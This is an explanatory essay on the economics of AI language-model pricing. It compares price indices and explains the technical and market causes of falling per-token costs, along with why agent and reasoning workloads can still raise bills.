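Zhu's index gives an obscure model the same weight as a bestseller. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, could avoid this because they had weekly sales data. The data cover 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 and come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from most major companies and can switch between them by changing one line of text.

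They computed several price series from the same data:

- The hedonic index fell 71% a year. It gives more weight to models that sell more tokens, and it holds constant speed, the amount of text a model can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open, as well as capability.
- The average price that buyers paid per token fell 17% a year.
- The matched-model index fell 14% a year when every version counted equally. Weighted by tokens, it rose about 11% a year.

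The rise is mostly due to two popular versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. In any given week, only 3.5% of paid versions changed price, and when the price of a heavily used version changed, it was as likely to go up as down. Luna's 80% cut is an exception. Developers compete by releasing new versions, and the old ones keep their prices but lose customers.

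The price of constant quality fell by 71% a year (about 1.24 in logs), while the average price paid fell by only 17% (about 0.19). This suggests that buyers took about 85% of the gain as better models and only 15% as lower prices, though the comparison is rough because the two series average prices in different ways.

Buyers at the top of the market may see no saving in the price per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked list prices in separate price bands, without adjusting for quality. Prices in the cheapest band halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies, because Du defined a flagship as a model costing more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model launched at $4 would count as mid-range, so the flagship band can't show much of a fall.

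Zhang and colleagues' 71% fall is much larger than Zhu's 40%, probably in part because they weight by sales. For the 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's hedonic index fell about sevenfold unweighted (1.94 in logs) and more than twentyfold when weighted by tokens (3.07 in logs). The sample is too small to trust the sizes of these falls, and Zhu relies only on the direction of the effect, which makes sense because buyers move to models that offer better value. Zhang and colleagues' data also start eleven months earlier, so they include most of 2024, when GPT-4-level models got much cheaper.

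Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and large companies with negotiated contracts are missing. A company that has spent months testing a model before using it will switch more slowly, so 71% is probably too fast a rate for the whole market. Neither study covers private discounts. If those discounts grew, the prices large customers paid fell faster than list prices.

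### The OECD's indicator

André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) built a quality-adjusted price index for the OECD that fell 80% in two years, which they report in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*. Zhu dates the fall to the period from March 2023 to January 2025 and calculates an annual rate of 0.88 in logs, or about 58%. The researchers also tracked what they call the AI Economic Frontier, the models with the best available trade-off between price and performance. On average, cheaper and better models replaced 30% of those on the frontier every month.

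The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 update, estimates that language model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That period is 27 months, compared with 22 for the earlier figure, so the annual fall was closer to 50%. The slowdown may not be real, because the earlier figure also covered image and audio models.

OECD's *AIKoD data* gives the method for calculating the price of a language model:

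price = 0.75 × (input price) + 0.25 × (output price) × (reasoning coefficient)

The coefficient allows for hidden reasoning tokens. For example, if a model is priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and writes 2,000 hidden tokens for every 500 visible ones, the user pays for five output tokens for each one they see. Its price is then 0.75 × $2 + 0.25 × $10 × 5 = $14 per million tokens, against $4 for the same model without reasoning. (The OECD's wording seems to invert the ratio, but that would make reasoning models look cheaper, which doesn't fit the coefficient's stated purpose.) The OECD's price therefore partly reflects how many tokens a model uses, while Zhu's per-token index doesn't.

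When several companies host a model, the OECD takes the average of their prices. If one host sells an open-weight model for 10 cents and another for 90 cents, the OECD counts it at 50 cents, while the threshold method would use 10 cents.

The same research project also shows a much larger fall when only cheap models are counted. In an early 2025 column for the Korean newspaper Herald Business, a coauthor of the OECD paper wrote that models comparable to GPT-4 cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's March 2023 price. Over roughly the same two years, the index for the whole market fell only fivefold. A hundredfold fall in two years is tenfold a year, close to the estimates from the threshold method.

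### Reconciling the indices with the thirteenfold fall

Looking at the cheapest model instead of the whole market explains much of the gap in the OECD's data, but less in Zhu's. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell 37% a year (0.46 in logs) for models better than the median model on sale in January 2025, and 57% a year (0.84 in logs) for models better than three quarters of those on sale then, both well below 92%.

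Differences in period and capability level probably explain part of the remaining gap. Epoch AI's estimate goes back to 2023, while Zhu's begins in January 2025, when small, cheap models were already plentiful. A capability level that half the models on sale had already reached is also an old one, and Epoch AI found that costs fall much more slowly for old levels.

Epoch AI also measured the price per answer instead of per token, using the cheapest combination of reasoning setting and token allowance that reached each score. An index of prices per token leaves out the savings from shorter answers, which were a large part of the drop from o3 to Luna.

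Zhu's results suggest that leaked benchmark questions exaggerate the price fall in a hedonic index as well as in the threshold estimates. Leaks therefore probably make all these methods overstate the fall somewhat, except the matched-model indices, which use no benchmarks. Nobody has yet run all the methods on the same models over the same months, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes.

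The table converts each rate into dollars for an example regulator that spends $36,000 a year on sorting complaints, assuming the number of complaints stays the same.

| Measure | Fall in a year | The $36,000 bill a year later | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index (Zhu) | 7% | $33,500 | What happens to the price of the models already on sale? |
| Average price paid (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | $29,900 | What do buyers pay per token, including those who move to better models? |
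| Hedonic index (Zhu) | 40% | $21,600 | How fast does the price of constant capability fall across everything on the list? |
| Language-model index (OECD) | about 50% | $18,000 | The same, with an allowance for hidden reasoning tokens |
| Hedonic index (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | $10,400 | How fast does it fall among the models that easily switching buyers use? |
| Cost of a test score (Epoch AI) | 92% | $2,800 | What is the least that the same score can cost? |

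An owner who never changes model should budget using the first row, and even that may be optimistic, since some popular models have become more expensive. The last row applies only to an owner who keeps looking for the cheapest adequate model and pays to test it each time. For a small application, this testing can easily cost more than it saves on tokens.

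## What makes the same capability cheaper to supply?

The cost of supplying an answer is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the cost of producing each one, and the buyer pays that plus the provider's margin. A price can therefore fall because answers get shorter, tokens get cheaper to produce, or the provider accepts a thinner margin. Shorter answers explain much of the price drop from o3 to Luna. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company trained that family of models to complete tasks more directly. Most known techniques, however, lower the cost per token.

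### Serving a token

The cost of a token is a chip's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it handles in that hour. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips, gives figures for DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight model. A GB200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, costs a very large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own and run. At the slowest of three reply speeds, a million tokens cost 8.2 cents, which implies that the chip handles about 22.7 million tokens an hour, input and output together. Doubling that to 45.4 million at the same hourly cost would lower the cost of a million tokens to 4.1 cents. A company that rents the chip also pays the owner's margin. If the rent were $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost 13.2 cents at the original rate and 6.6 cents at the doubled rate.

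Nvidia's older H100 costs only $1.17 an hour, but its tokens cost 59 cents per million, because it handles about 2 million an hour.

Faster replies cost more because the chip has to serve fewer people at once. On the GB300, a later version of the GB200, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of 5.2 cents per million tokens with about 690 users at a time, and 66.7 cents, about 13 times as much, when the same model served about 23.

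Idle time also raises the cost of running a model. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% use only the model and the number of tokens as inputs, so they can't account for idle time. One published comparison of owned and rented models assumes that the chip is fully busy for 160 working hours a month. If the owner also pays for the other 570 hours, the 8.2 cents rises to about 37. A provider with thousands of customers can fill those hours much more easily than an insurer that sorts its own letters.

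### More tokens from the same chip

The biggest saving comes from batching, which means serving many users in one pass. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights out of memory, and they can use one reading for everybody in the batch. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this through for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per output token, or 869 milliseconds per batch of replies with small overheads. Each extra user adds 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can do both at once, so the slower one sets the pace:

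time for a batch of B users = the larger of (869 + 0.5B) and 1.5B milliseconds

With 100 users the batch takes 919 milliseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 output tokens a second. With 869 users it takes about 1,300 milliseconds and the rack produces about 667,000, so each token costs a sixth as much. Past that point the arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Long inputs bring the limit much sooner, at about 130 users for 25,000 input tokens. (Real racks fall short of these numbers. After comparing its model with actual test runs, Epoch AI cut its throughput estimate by more than a third.)

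Lower-precision arithmetic reduces how much data must be read. Developers long stored each weight in 16 bits. Kimi K2.6 uses 4, which shrinks a trillion weights from 2,000 gigabytes to 500 and cuts the time to read them by the same factor. According to Epoch AI, 8-bit formats are now common for both inference and training. Rounding the weights can make a model's answers worse, though, and a buyer can't easily see that it has happened.

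Caching avoids repeated work. While a model writes, the chips keep a processed form of the text so far, called the KV cache, so they don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Prompt caching reuses that stored form in later requests. It works only if the new request starts with exactly the same text, which is why OpenAI's coding agent only adds new material at the end. An application can save work the same way by putting its fixed instructions first and the customer's letter last.

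In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold for writing output, but 1.6- to 2-fold overall, because the technique doesn't help with reading the input.

Serving software keeps improving after a chip is installed. OpenAI had its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrite the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI also made token generation over 15% more efficient with a better draft model. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists a result for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Nvidia's B300 chip that is 56% cheaper than the 2 October 2026 result for the same model and chip, so the saving very likely came from the software or its settings.

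### Smaller models

Gundlach and colleagues explained in a post that preceded their paper that the number of weights a model uses for each token has the most influence on its serving cost. Arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to that number, so each token costs less to serve if a smaller model can reach the same score.

Developers can improve a small model by training it on far more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Llama 3.2 3B, which matched its MMLU score three years later, has about 3.2 billion weights, 55 times fewer, and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The price fell a thousandfold, which leaves a factor of roughly 18 to be explained by better chips, better serving and thinner margins. Training a model of that size on this much data costs more than is strictly necessary, but the developer pays for it once and saves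 on every answer afterwards.

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The large model writes answers and worked solutions, or supplies its probabilities for each next word, and the small model learns to reproduce them. This output teaches the small model more per token than ordinary web text, which is full of errors and irrelevant detail. Meta used distillation for Llama 3.2 3B. The method helps explain why the price of reaching a given score falls so soon after a model first reaches it, since developers can use an expensive model to train a cheaper one once the expensive model exists.

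A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6 appears to use about 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time, or 3%. This reduces the arithmetic proportionally, but the provider still has to keep all the weights in memory, so the design saves money mainly with large batches. Gundlach and colleagues found that among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts designs were usually the cheapest way to get a high score on GPQA Diamond, while ordinary "dense" models were cheapest at low scores and levelled off at about 60% correct. They warn that the mixture-of-experts models are also newer, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. Still, small dense models are probably the first to consider for a complaint sorter that needs only modest ability.

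### How much each cause contributes

No provider publishes its serving costs in enough detail to add these effects up, so Gundlach and colleagues inferred them from prices. They started from the total price decline of 5 to 10 times a year and removed one cause at a time. They looked at open-weight models alone, because competition among hosts should keep those models' prices close to the cost of running them, leaving little change in margins. Then they divided out the yearly fall in the price of chip performance, which they took to be 30%.

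| Fall in cost per year at a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, chip prices divided out | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 90% interval for the row above | 1.5× to 6.8× | 1.4× to 7.9× |

They attribute the remaining threefold to algorithms, a term they define broadly to include better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and serving software. Comparing the first two rows gives a rough size for competition, about 1.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold on AIME. The two figures differ so much that the competition estimate isn't very useful on its own.

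The hardware step holds up better than it first appears. The title of the source for the 30% figure describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost. Correcting for that would raise the algorithmic share on GPQA Diamond to about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI has since estimated that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which would lower the share to about 3.1-fold.

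Both figures use the peak speed on the chip's data sheet, however, and real serving depends heavily on memory. By peak speed, a GB200 gave about 1.8 times as much per dollar as an H100. In SemiAnalysis' tests its tokens were 7 times cheaper, and 20 times cheaper at the fastest replies. The two chips are roughly two years apart, so a sevenfold gain is about 2.7-fold a year, and dividing by that would leave only 1.7-fold for algorithms. This is too harsh on algorithms, because hosts didn't all switch during the study, and the tests ran on more mature software than they had then. The earlier post also offers a useful check. It compared the prices of old and new open models at roughly the same time, when every host could use the same chips, and a regression still gave a fall of 3- to 4-fold a year. (A second method in the post gave about 12-fold.)

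A bigger problem is that the threefold figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. With all the open models included, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond falls 1.2-fold a year, and after adjusting for improvements in chips, it rises slightly. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers aren't aiming for the cheapest score on a particular test, which seems right. But then "threefold a year" describes the best use of new techniques rather than the typical new model.

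### Do open-weight hosts sell at cost?

The method depends on the lowest open-model price being close to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more token. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to competing hosts of six open models. The price of the same model differed by up to 8.8 times between hosts. Some of that difference reflects speed, since more expensive hosts replied faster in all 21 of the larger comparisons, but price had almost no relation to accuracy.

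This partly supports using the lowest price, because it excludes what customers pay for quick replies. But in 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host's accuracy was more than five percentage points below that of the best host. For Llama 3.1 8B, all five hosts classified text perfectly, and the cheapest charged 2.5 cents. On maths problems their accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, and the cheapest host that came close to the best charged 22 cents. He and colleagues used small samples for these tasks, but an owner who moves to the cheapest host should test it on the actual job.

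Hosts may also copy prices instead of basing them on costs. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese platform with 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. For many models, the hosts' list prices clustered near the developer's own.

A rough comparison with serving costs supports the same conclusion. The cheapest host in He and colleagues' data charged about 50 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is about the same size as R1. That is close to SemiAnalysis' serving cost of 59 cents for R1 on the H100 and far above its 8.2 cents on the GB200. The two sources count tokens differently, but that explains only part of the gap. Hosts whose chips are older or idle at night may well be charging about their average cost, while the marginal cost on a busy modern chip looks several times lower.

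A steady margin cancels out in a yearly rate, so only a change in the margin distorts it. The assumption is therefore good enough for a rough rate of decline, but it is little help in estimating how far a price could fall if hosts competed harder.

Closed models leave more room for margins. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, it cut the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20% and left the flagship Sol unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency. It gives figures for two improvements, a 20% saving from rewritten code and 15% more efficient generation, which together save about 30%. That is enough to explain Terra's cut but not Luna's. Epoch AI had guessed in May that OpenAI sold its GPT models at a gross margin of 50%. If Luna had that margin and OpenAI gave up all of it on top of the efficiency savings, the price would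 have fallen 65%. The rest would have to come from better load balancing, for which OpenAI gives no figure, or from a high launch price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came three weeks after launch, as cheaper Chinese open-weight models put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Chips, memory and power

Supply is growing fast, but demand seems to be growing faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model like Kimi K2.6 was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. It calls the comparison uncertain, partly because nobody knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer estimate from November, in which capacity for agents (models that work through long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Chips have been gaining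 memory and faster connections as well as arithmetic speed, and long tasks most need the memory and connections.

Memory is the tightest part of the supply. AI chips used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory made in 2025, and its price jumped in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that this memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. More expensive memory raises the hourly cost of a chip, which is the numerator in the serving cost calculation.

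Power limits how many chips can run more than it affects the cost of a token. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner spreads the building cost over five years, operation is about a tenth of the total, and electricity is only part of that. But a company that can't get a grid connection can't add capacity at any price. The investor Tunguz predicts that inference prices will rise, and quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as expecting no relief from shortages until 2028.

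*The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes this to price cuts and to customers moving to cheaper models. Epoch AI had expected a shortage to push up the price of the largest models while everyday users moved to smaller ones. Users have moved to smaller models, but list prices for the largest have not shown the expected rise so far, since GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than GPT-6 Astra did.

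### What can continue

Several of the savings are one-off. A provider that has gone from 16-bit to 4-bit weights has already cut the memory they need fourfold, and can halve it at most twice more before reaching one bit. Batching stops helping once arithmetic is the bottleneck. Eliminating a 50% margin halves the price, but a host that already sells near cost has almost no margin to cut.

Better chips should keep lowering costs for at least another generation. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that early samples of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system ran DeepSeek R1 at 5 times the performance per dollar of the GB200 and 5.4 times the performance per megawatt, which would also ease the power limit. How much of this gain reaches buyers depends on how many chips Nvidia can make and what it charges for them.

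Distillation and better training data have no obvious limit while frontier models keep improving. In June 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards's finding that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January, so new abilities reach competing hosts quickly. But the models that supply an old, modest capability are already small, which leaves less room to shrink them further. Prices for Gundlach and colleagues' lowest group of models fell 1.7-fold a year, not much faster than the 1.5-fold that Epoch AI estimates for chips alone.

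## Why can bills rise while capability gets cheaper?

An application's bill is the number of calls it makes, times the tokens in each call, times the price per token. Cheaper models lower only the price. Moving to a newer model often also brings long reasoning or an agent design, which increase the number of calls and the tokens in each call.

Suppose the regulator that sorts 994,000 complaints a year started in March 2026 with GPT-5.4, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and moved in November to GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10.

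| Design | Input / output tokens per complaint | Cost per complaint | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 2,000 / 500 | 1.25 cents | $12,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, the same call | 2,000 / 500 | 0.9 cents | $8,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol with 2,000 reasoning tokens | 2,000 / 2,500 | 2.9 cents | $28,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol as an agent, ten calls | 87,500 / 5,000 | 22.5 cents | $223,700 |

In the last row, the model looks things up before it decides, such as earlier complaints about the same bank. Each call adds 1,500 tokens to the conversation, 500 that the model writes and 1,000 that come back from the lookup. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the application sends the whole conversation again every time. The first call has 2,000 input tokens, the second 3,500 and the tenth 15,500. For n calls the total is:

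input tokens = 2,000n + 1,500 × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of n, so twenty calls would need 325,000 input tokens, nearly four times as many as ten calls. The agent costs 18 times as much per complaint as GPT-5.4 did, even though every token is cheaper. The extra cost may be worthwhile if the agent also drafts a good reply, but a regulator that only wants a category is paying for work it doesn't need.

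### Tokens per task

It's hard to predict from a price list how many tokens a new model will use. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4 when it came out on 24 April 2026, and OpenAI expected shorter answers to offset part of the increase. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reports that, in OpenRouter's usage logs, answers to inputs of more than 10,000 tokens were 19% to 34% shorter, but answers to inputs of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens were 52% longer. The average cost per million tokens rose 49% to 92%, depending on the length of the input. For the inputs that got longer answers, it rose 69%, although longer answers at double the price should have more than doubled it. A larger share of cached input might explain this. The logs end in April, so they cover at most a week of GPT-5.5's use.

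Most recent models also let the customer choose how much reasoning they do. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked for the same drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at three reasoning settings. The drawings cost 11.55, 17.70 and 88.71 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 18.37, 33.85 and 63.21 cents with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was cheaper at the two lower settings but cost 40% more at the top one, even though its price per token was 20% lower. The request is only a few words long, so nearly all of the cost is for output, and at the top setting the newer model produced about 22,000 tokens against 12,600 for the older one. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so a second run might give different results.

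Newer models can also use fewer tokens. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Prices fell by 20% for ordinary tokens and 60% for cached input, which is too little to explain the whole saving.

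Two models at the same list price can produce very different bills. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 and $50, but running Artificial Analysis's whole test suite cost $13,129 on Fable 5.1 and $5,324 on Astra (figures reproduced in Willison 2026). Willison also found that Anthropic's new tokenizer can increase token counts by more than the 35% the company warns of. The English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came to 2,356 tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 on Sonnet 5, or 42% more. The increase was 27% for Python code and 1% for Mandarin.

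These effects help explain why Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task.

### The rising cost of the best model

For most of 2026 the top models also became more expensive per token. Solvimon's *The AI Pricing Index* (2026) lists the changes by date, and prices a standard workload of 1,000 requests a day with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens each. For OpenAI's most expensive main model, the list price and the resulting bill were:

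| Launch date in 2026 | Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $525 |
| 24 April | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $1,050 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $1,050 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1,800 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $1,440 |

Anthropic's prices took a similar path. Claude Fable 5 launched in June at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2 lowered the top-tier price to $8 and $40 on 9 November. Google instead launched Gemini 4 Carbon late in the year at $2 and $10, with prices scheduled to double on 1 December.

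A customer who always bought OpenAI's top model paid 2.7 times as much in November as in March for the same number of tokens. A customer who moved to GPT-6.2 Sol, which is very likely better than GPT-5.4, would have paid $360 a month instead of $525.

The cost of running the best model on a test has risen faster than the price of its tokens. For each model that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, AIME or SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running it on that test. That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a 1% gain in performance needs a hundred times more inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

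The range is wide because there were few record-setters, seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. Reasoning models also arrived during this period, and the jump they caused in tokens per answer may not happen again at the same pace. I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

Some of the progress on tests came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores improved about half as fast as they did without a cost limit. The difference was much smaller on the other two tests. On AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to run could match one from about three months earlier that cost $1 to run. So buyers who insist on the best score pay much more for a fairly short lead.

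### The dispute over agents

For agents, the important question is whether costs grow faster than the value of the work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes in half of its attempts. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much such work costs per hour of human time it replaces.

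Ord used a METR chart that plots the length of task several models could manage against the money spent. Each curve climbs and then flattens, so a model is cheap per hour of task up to a point and expensive near its limit. By Ord's reading, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. Models that could manage longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, and Ord worried that the headline trend might show what is possible at any price rather than what is practical.

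The chart is weak evidence because it covers only a handful of models, and METR had approximated the prices of o3 and GPT-5, two of the most expensive, from the price of o1. Ord acknowledged that the data justified asking the question but were too limited to answer it.

Ord also offers a reason costs would keep rising. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord argues that this mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the one-off expense of training over all its users, but longer outputs add to the cost of every call.

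Ord's estimate of how little reinforcement learning improves performance comes from two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for training is about half the slope for inference, so matching the gain from inference would take two hundredfold increases in training, or 10,000 times more. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the charts have few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope, and Denain cites a comparison in which one method's slope was more than twice another's.

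Denain accepts that the gains come largely through longer outputs, but disagrees about how long the expense lasts. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell about threefold. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold drop in eight months is about fivefold a year, the low end of the 5- to 10-fold annual decline that Denain estimates overall. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

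Newer figures from CatalystNeuro support this. The level of performance that cost $1.22 a task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August, 56 times less. Both results are based on benchmarks, though, and Denain concedes that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as good general agents, however well they are trained.

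A later analysis of METR's task-by-task data challenges Ord's reading. Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its horizon by the length of that horizon. But that budget also covers much longer tasks, which the model sometimes completes, and these successes help raise the horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of over $10. Across models, successful runs near the horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and that share didn't rise as the models improved. Even when only successes that cost less than a thirty-second of human pay were counted, the time horizon doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit on spending.

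This is better evidence on the trend than the chart Ord used, but it counts mainly the runs that worked. Failed attempts and checking add to the cost of each success. If a person would charge $240 for a job, an attempt at 3% of that price costs $7.20. If half of the attempts fail and checking each attempt takes $30 of somebody's time, a success costs $74.40, and the model accounts for less than a fifth of that. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole cost of handing the job to an AI.

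Even if AI's cost stays a constant share of human cost, the bill per task rises as the tasks get longer. If the horizon doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months and the AI's cost stays at 3% of a person's, the cost of a task at the horizon rises 12- to 16-fold a year. That is within the range Gundlach and colleagues found, although their tests had fixed questions, so the agreement may be partly luck. Denain's argument is the relevant one for jobs like sorting a complaint letter, which takes as long this year as last year.

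### How buyers respond to price

Economists measure the response to price by elasticity, the percentage rise in use that follows a 1% fall in price. When the price falls, spending stays the same if elasticity is one and rises if it is above one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure and found short-run elasticities just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price multiplies use by 2.14 and raises spending by 7%, while a tenfold fall in price raises spending by 26%.

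*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds a far weaker response to price. A 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the study compares different models, and cheap models are often worse, so it can't show how use changes when one model's price falls. The estimate from Demirer and colleagues is better suited to that question, though they call it preliminary.

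Neither number is large enough to explain the bills companies have complained about. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. It had set that budget before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become. Willison, who followed the story, thought that heavy users were using about ten times as many tokens in April 2026 as six months earlier. By August, rising bills were pushing companies to curb use and look for cheaper models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Most of the extra spending probably came from models becoming able to do more kinds of work, an effect that a short-run elasticity isn't designed to measure.

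Customers also trade up to more capable models. The typical token came from a model with an intelligence score of 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year, according to the 2026 journal version of the Demirer paper, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models kept about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much as open ones.

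Paying more per attempt can make sense when failures are expensive. PitchBook (2026) priced an agent's task of 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, and put the cost of a failure at $17. An attempt costs $1.20 on Claude Mythos 5 and $0.26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With illustrative success rates of 90% for Mythos 5 and 65% for Gemini, a finished task costs about $3.20 on Mythos 5 and $9.60 on Gemini, including failed attempts. Failures account for more of the total than tokens in both cases.

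### Caching, batches and routing

Caching saves the most money on agents, because they repeatedly send the same text. GPT-6.2 Sol charges 10 cents per million tokens for cached input instead of $2, and 25% more than the normal rate to store new input. Of the ten-call agent's 87,500 input tokens, 72,000 are repeated. Caching cuts the cost per complaint from 22.5 cents to 9.6, and the regulator's yearly bill from $223,700 to $95,400. It saves much less on the one-call sorter, about a tenth of its 2.9-cent cost if 1,500 of its 2,000 input tokens are fixed instructions.

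Real use can be even more lopsided. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison's coding agents read 57.6 million tokens from the cache, stored 0.8 million new ones and wrote only 0.3 million. This came to about $83 at list prices, and would have cost $516.62 more, or about seven times as much, without caching. Fable 5 charged $1 per million cached tokens. Fable 5.2 charges 20 cents, so the same day's work would cost about $32, or 62% less, although the headline price fell only 20%. Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that this cached rate undercut GPT-6 Astra's by 80%. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a cached rate of 40 cents.

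According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), OpenAI halves its prices for batches, as Anthropic does, and takes 30% off background requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight. Complaints can usually wait overnight, so batching them at half price would cut the regulator's bill for the reasoning version from $28,800 to $14,400. Batching suits agents less well, because each call has to wait for the one before.

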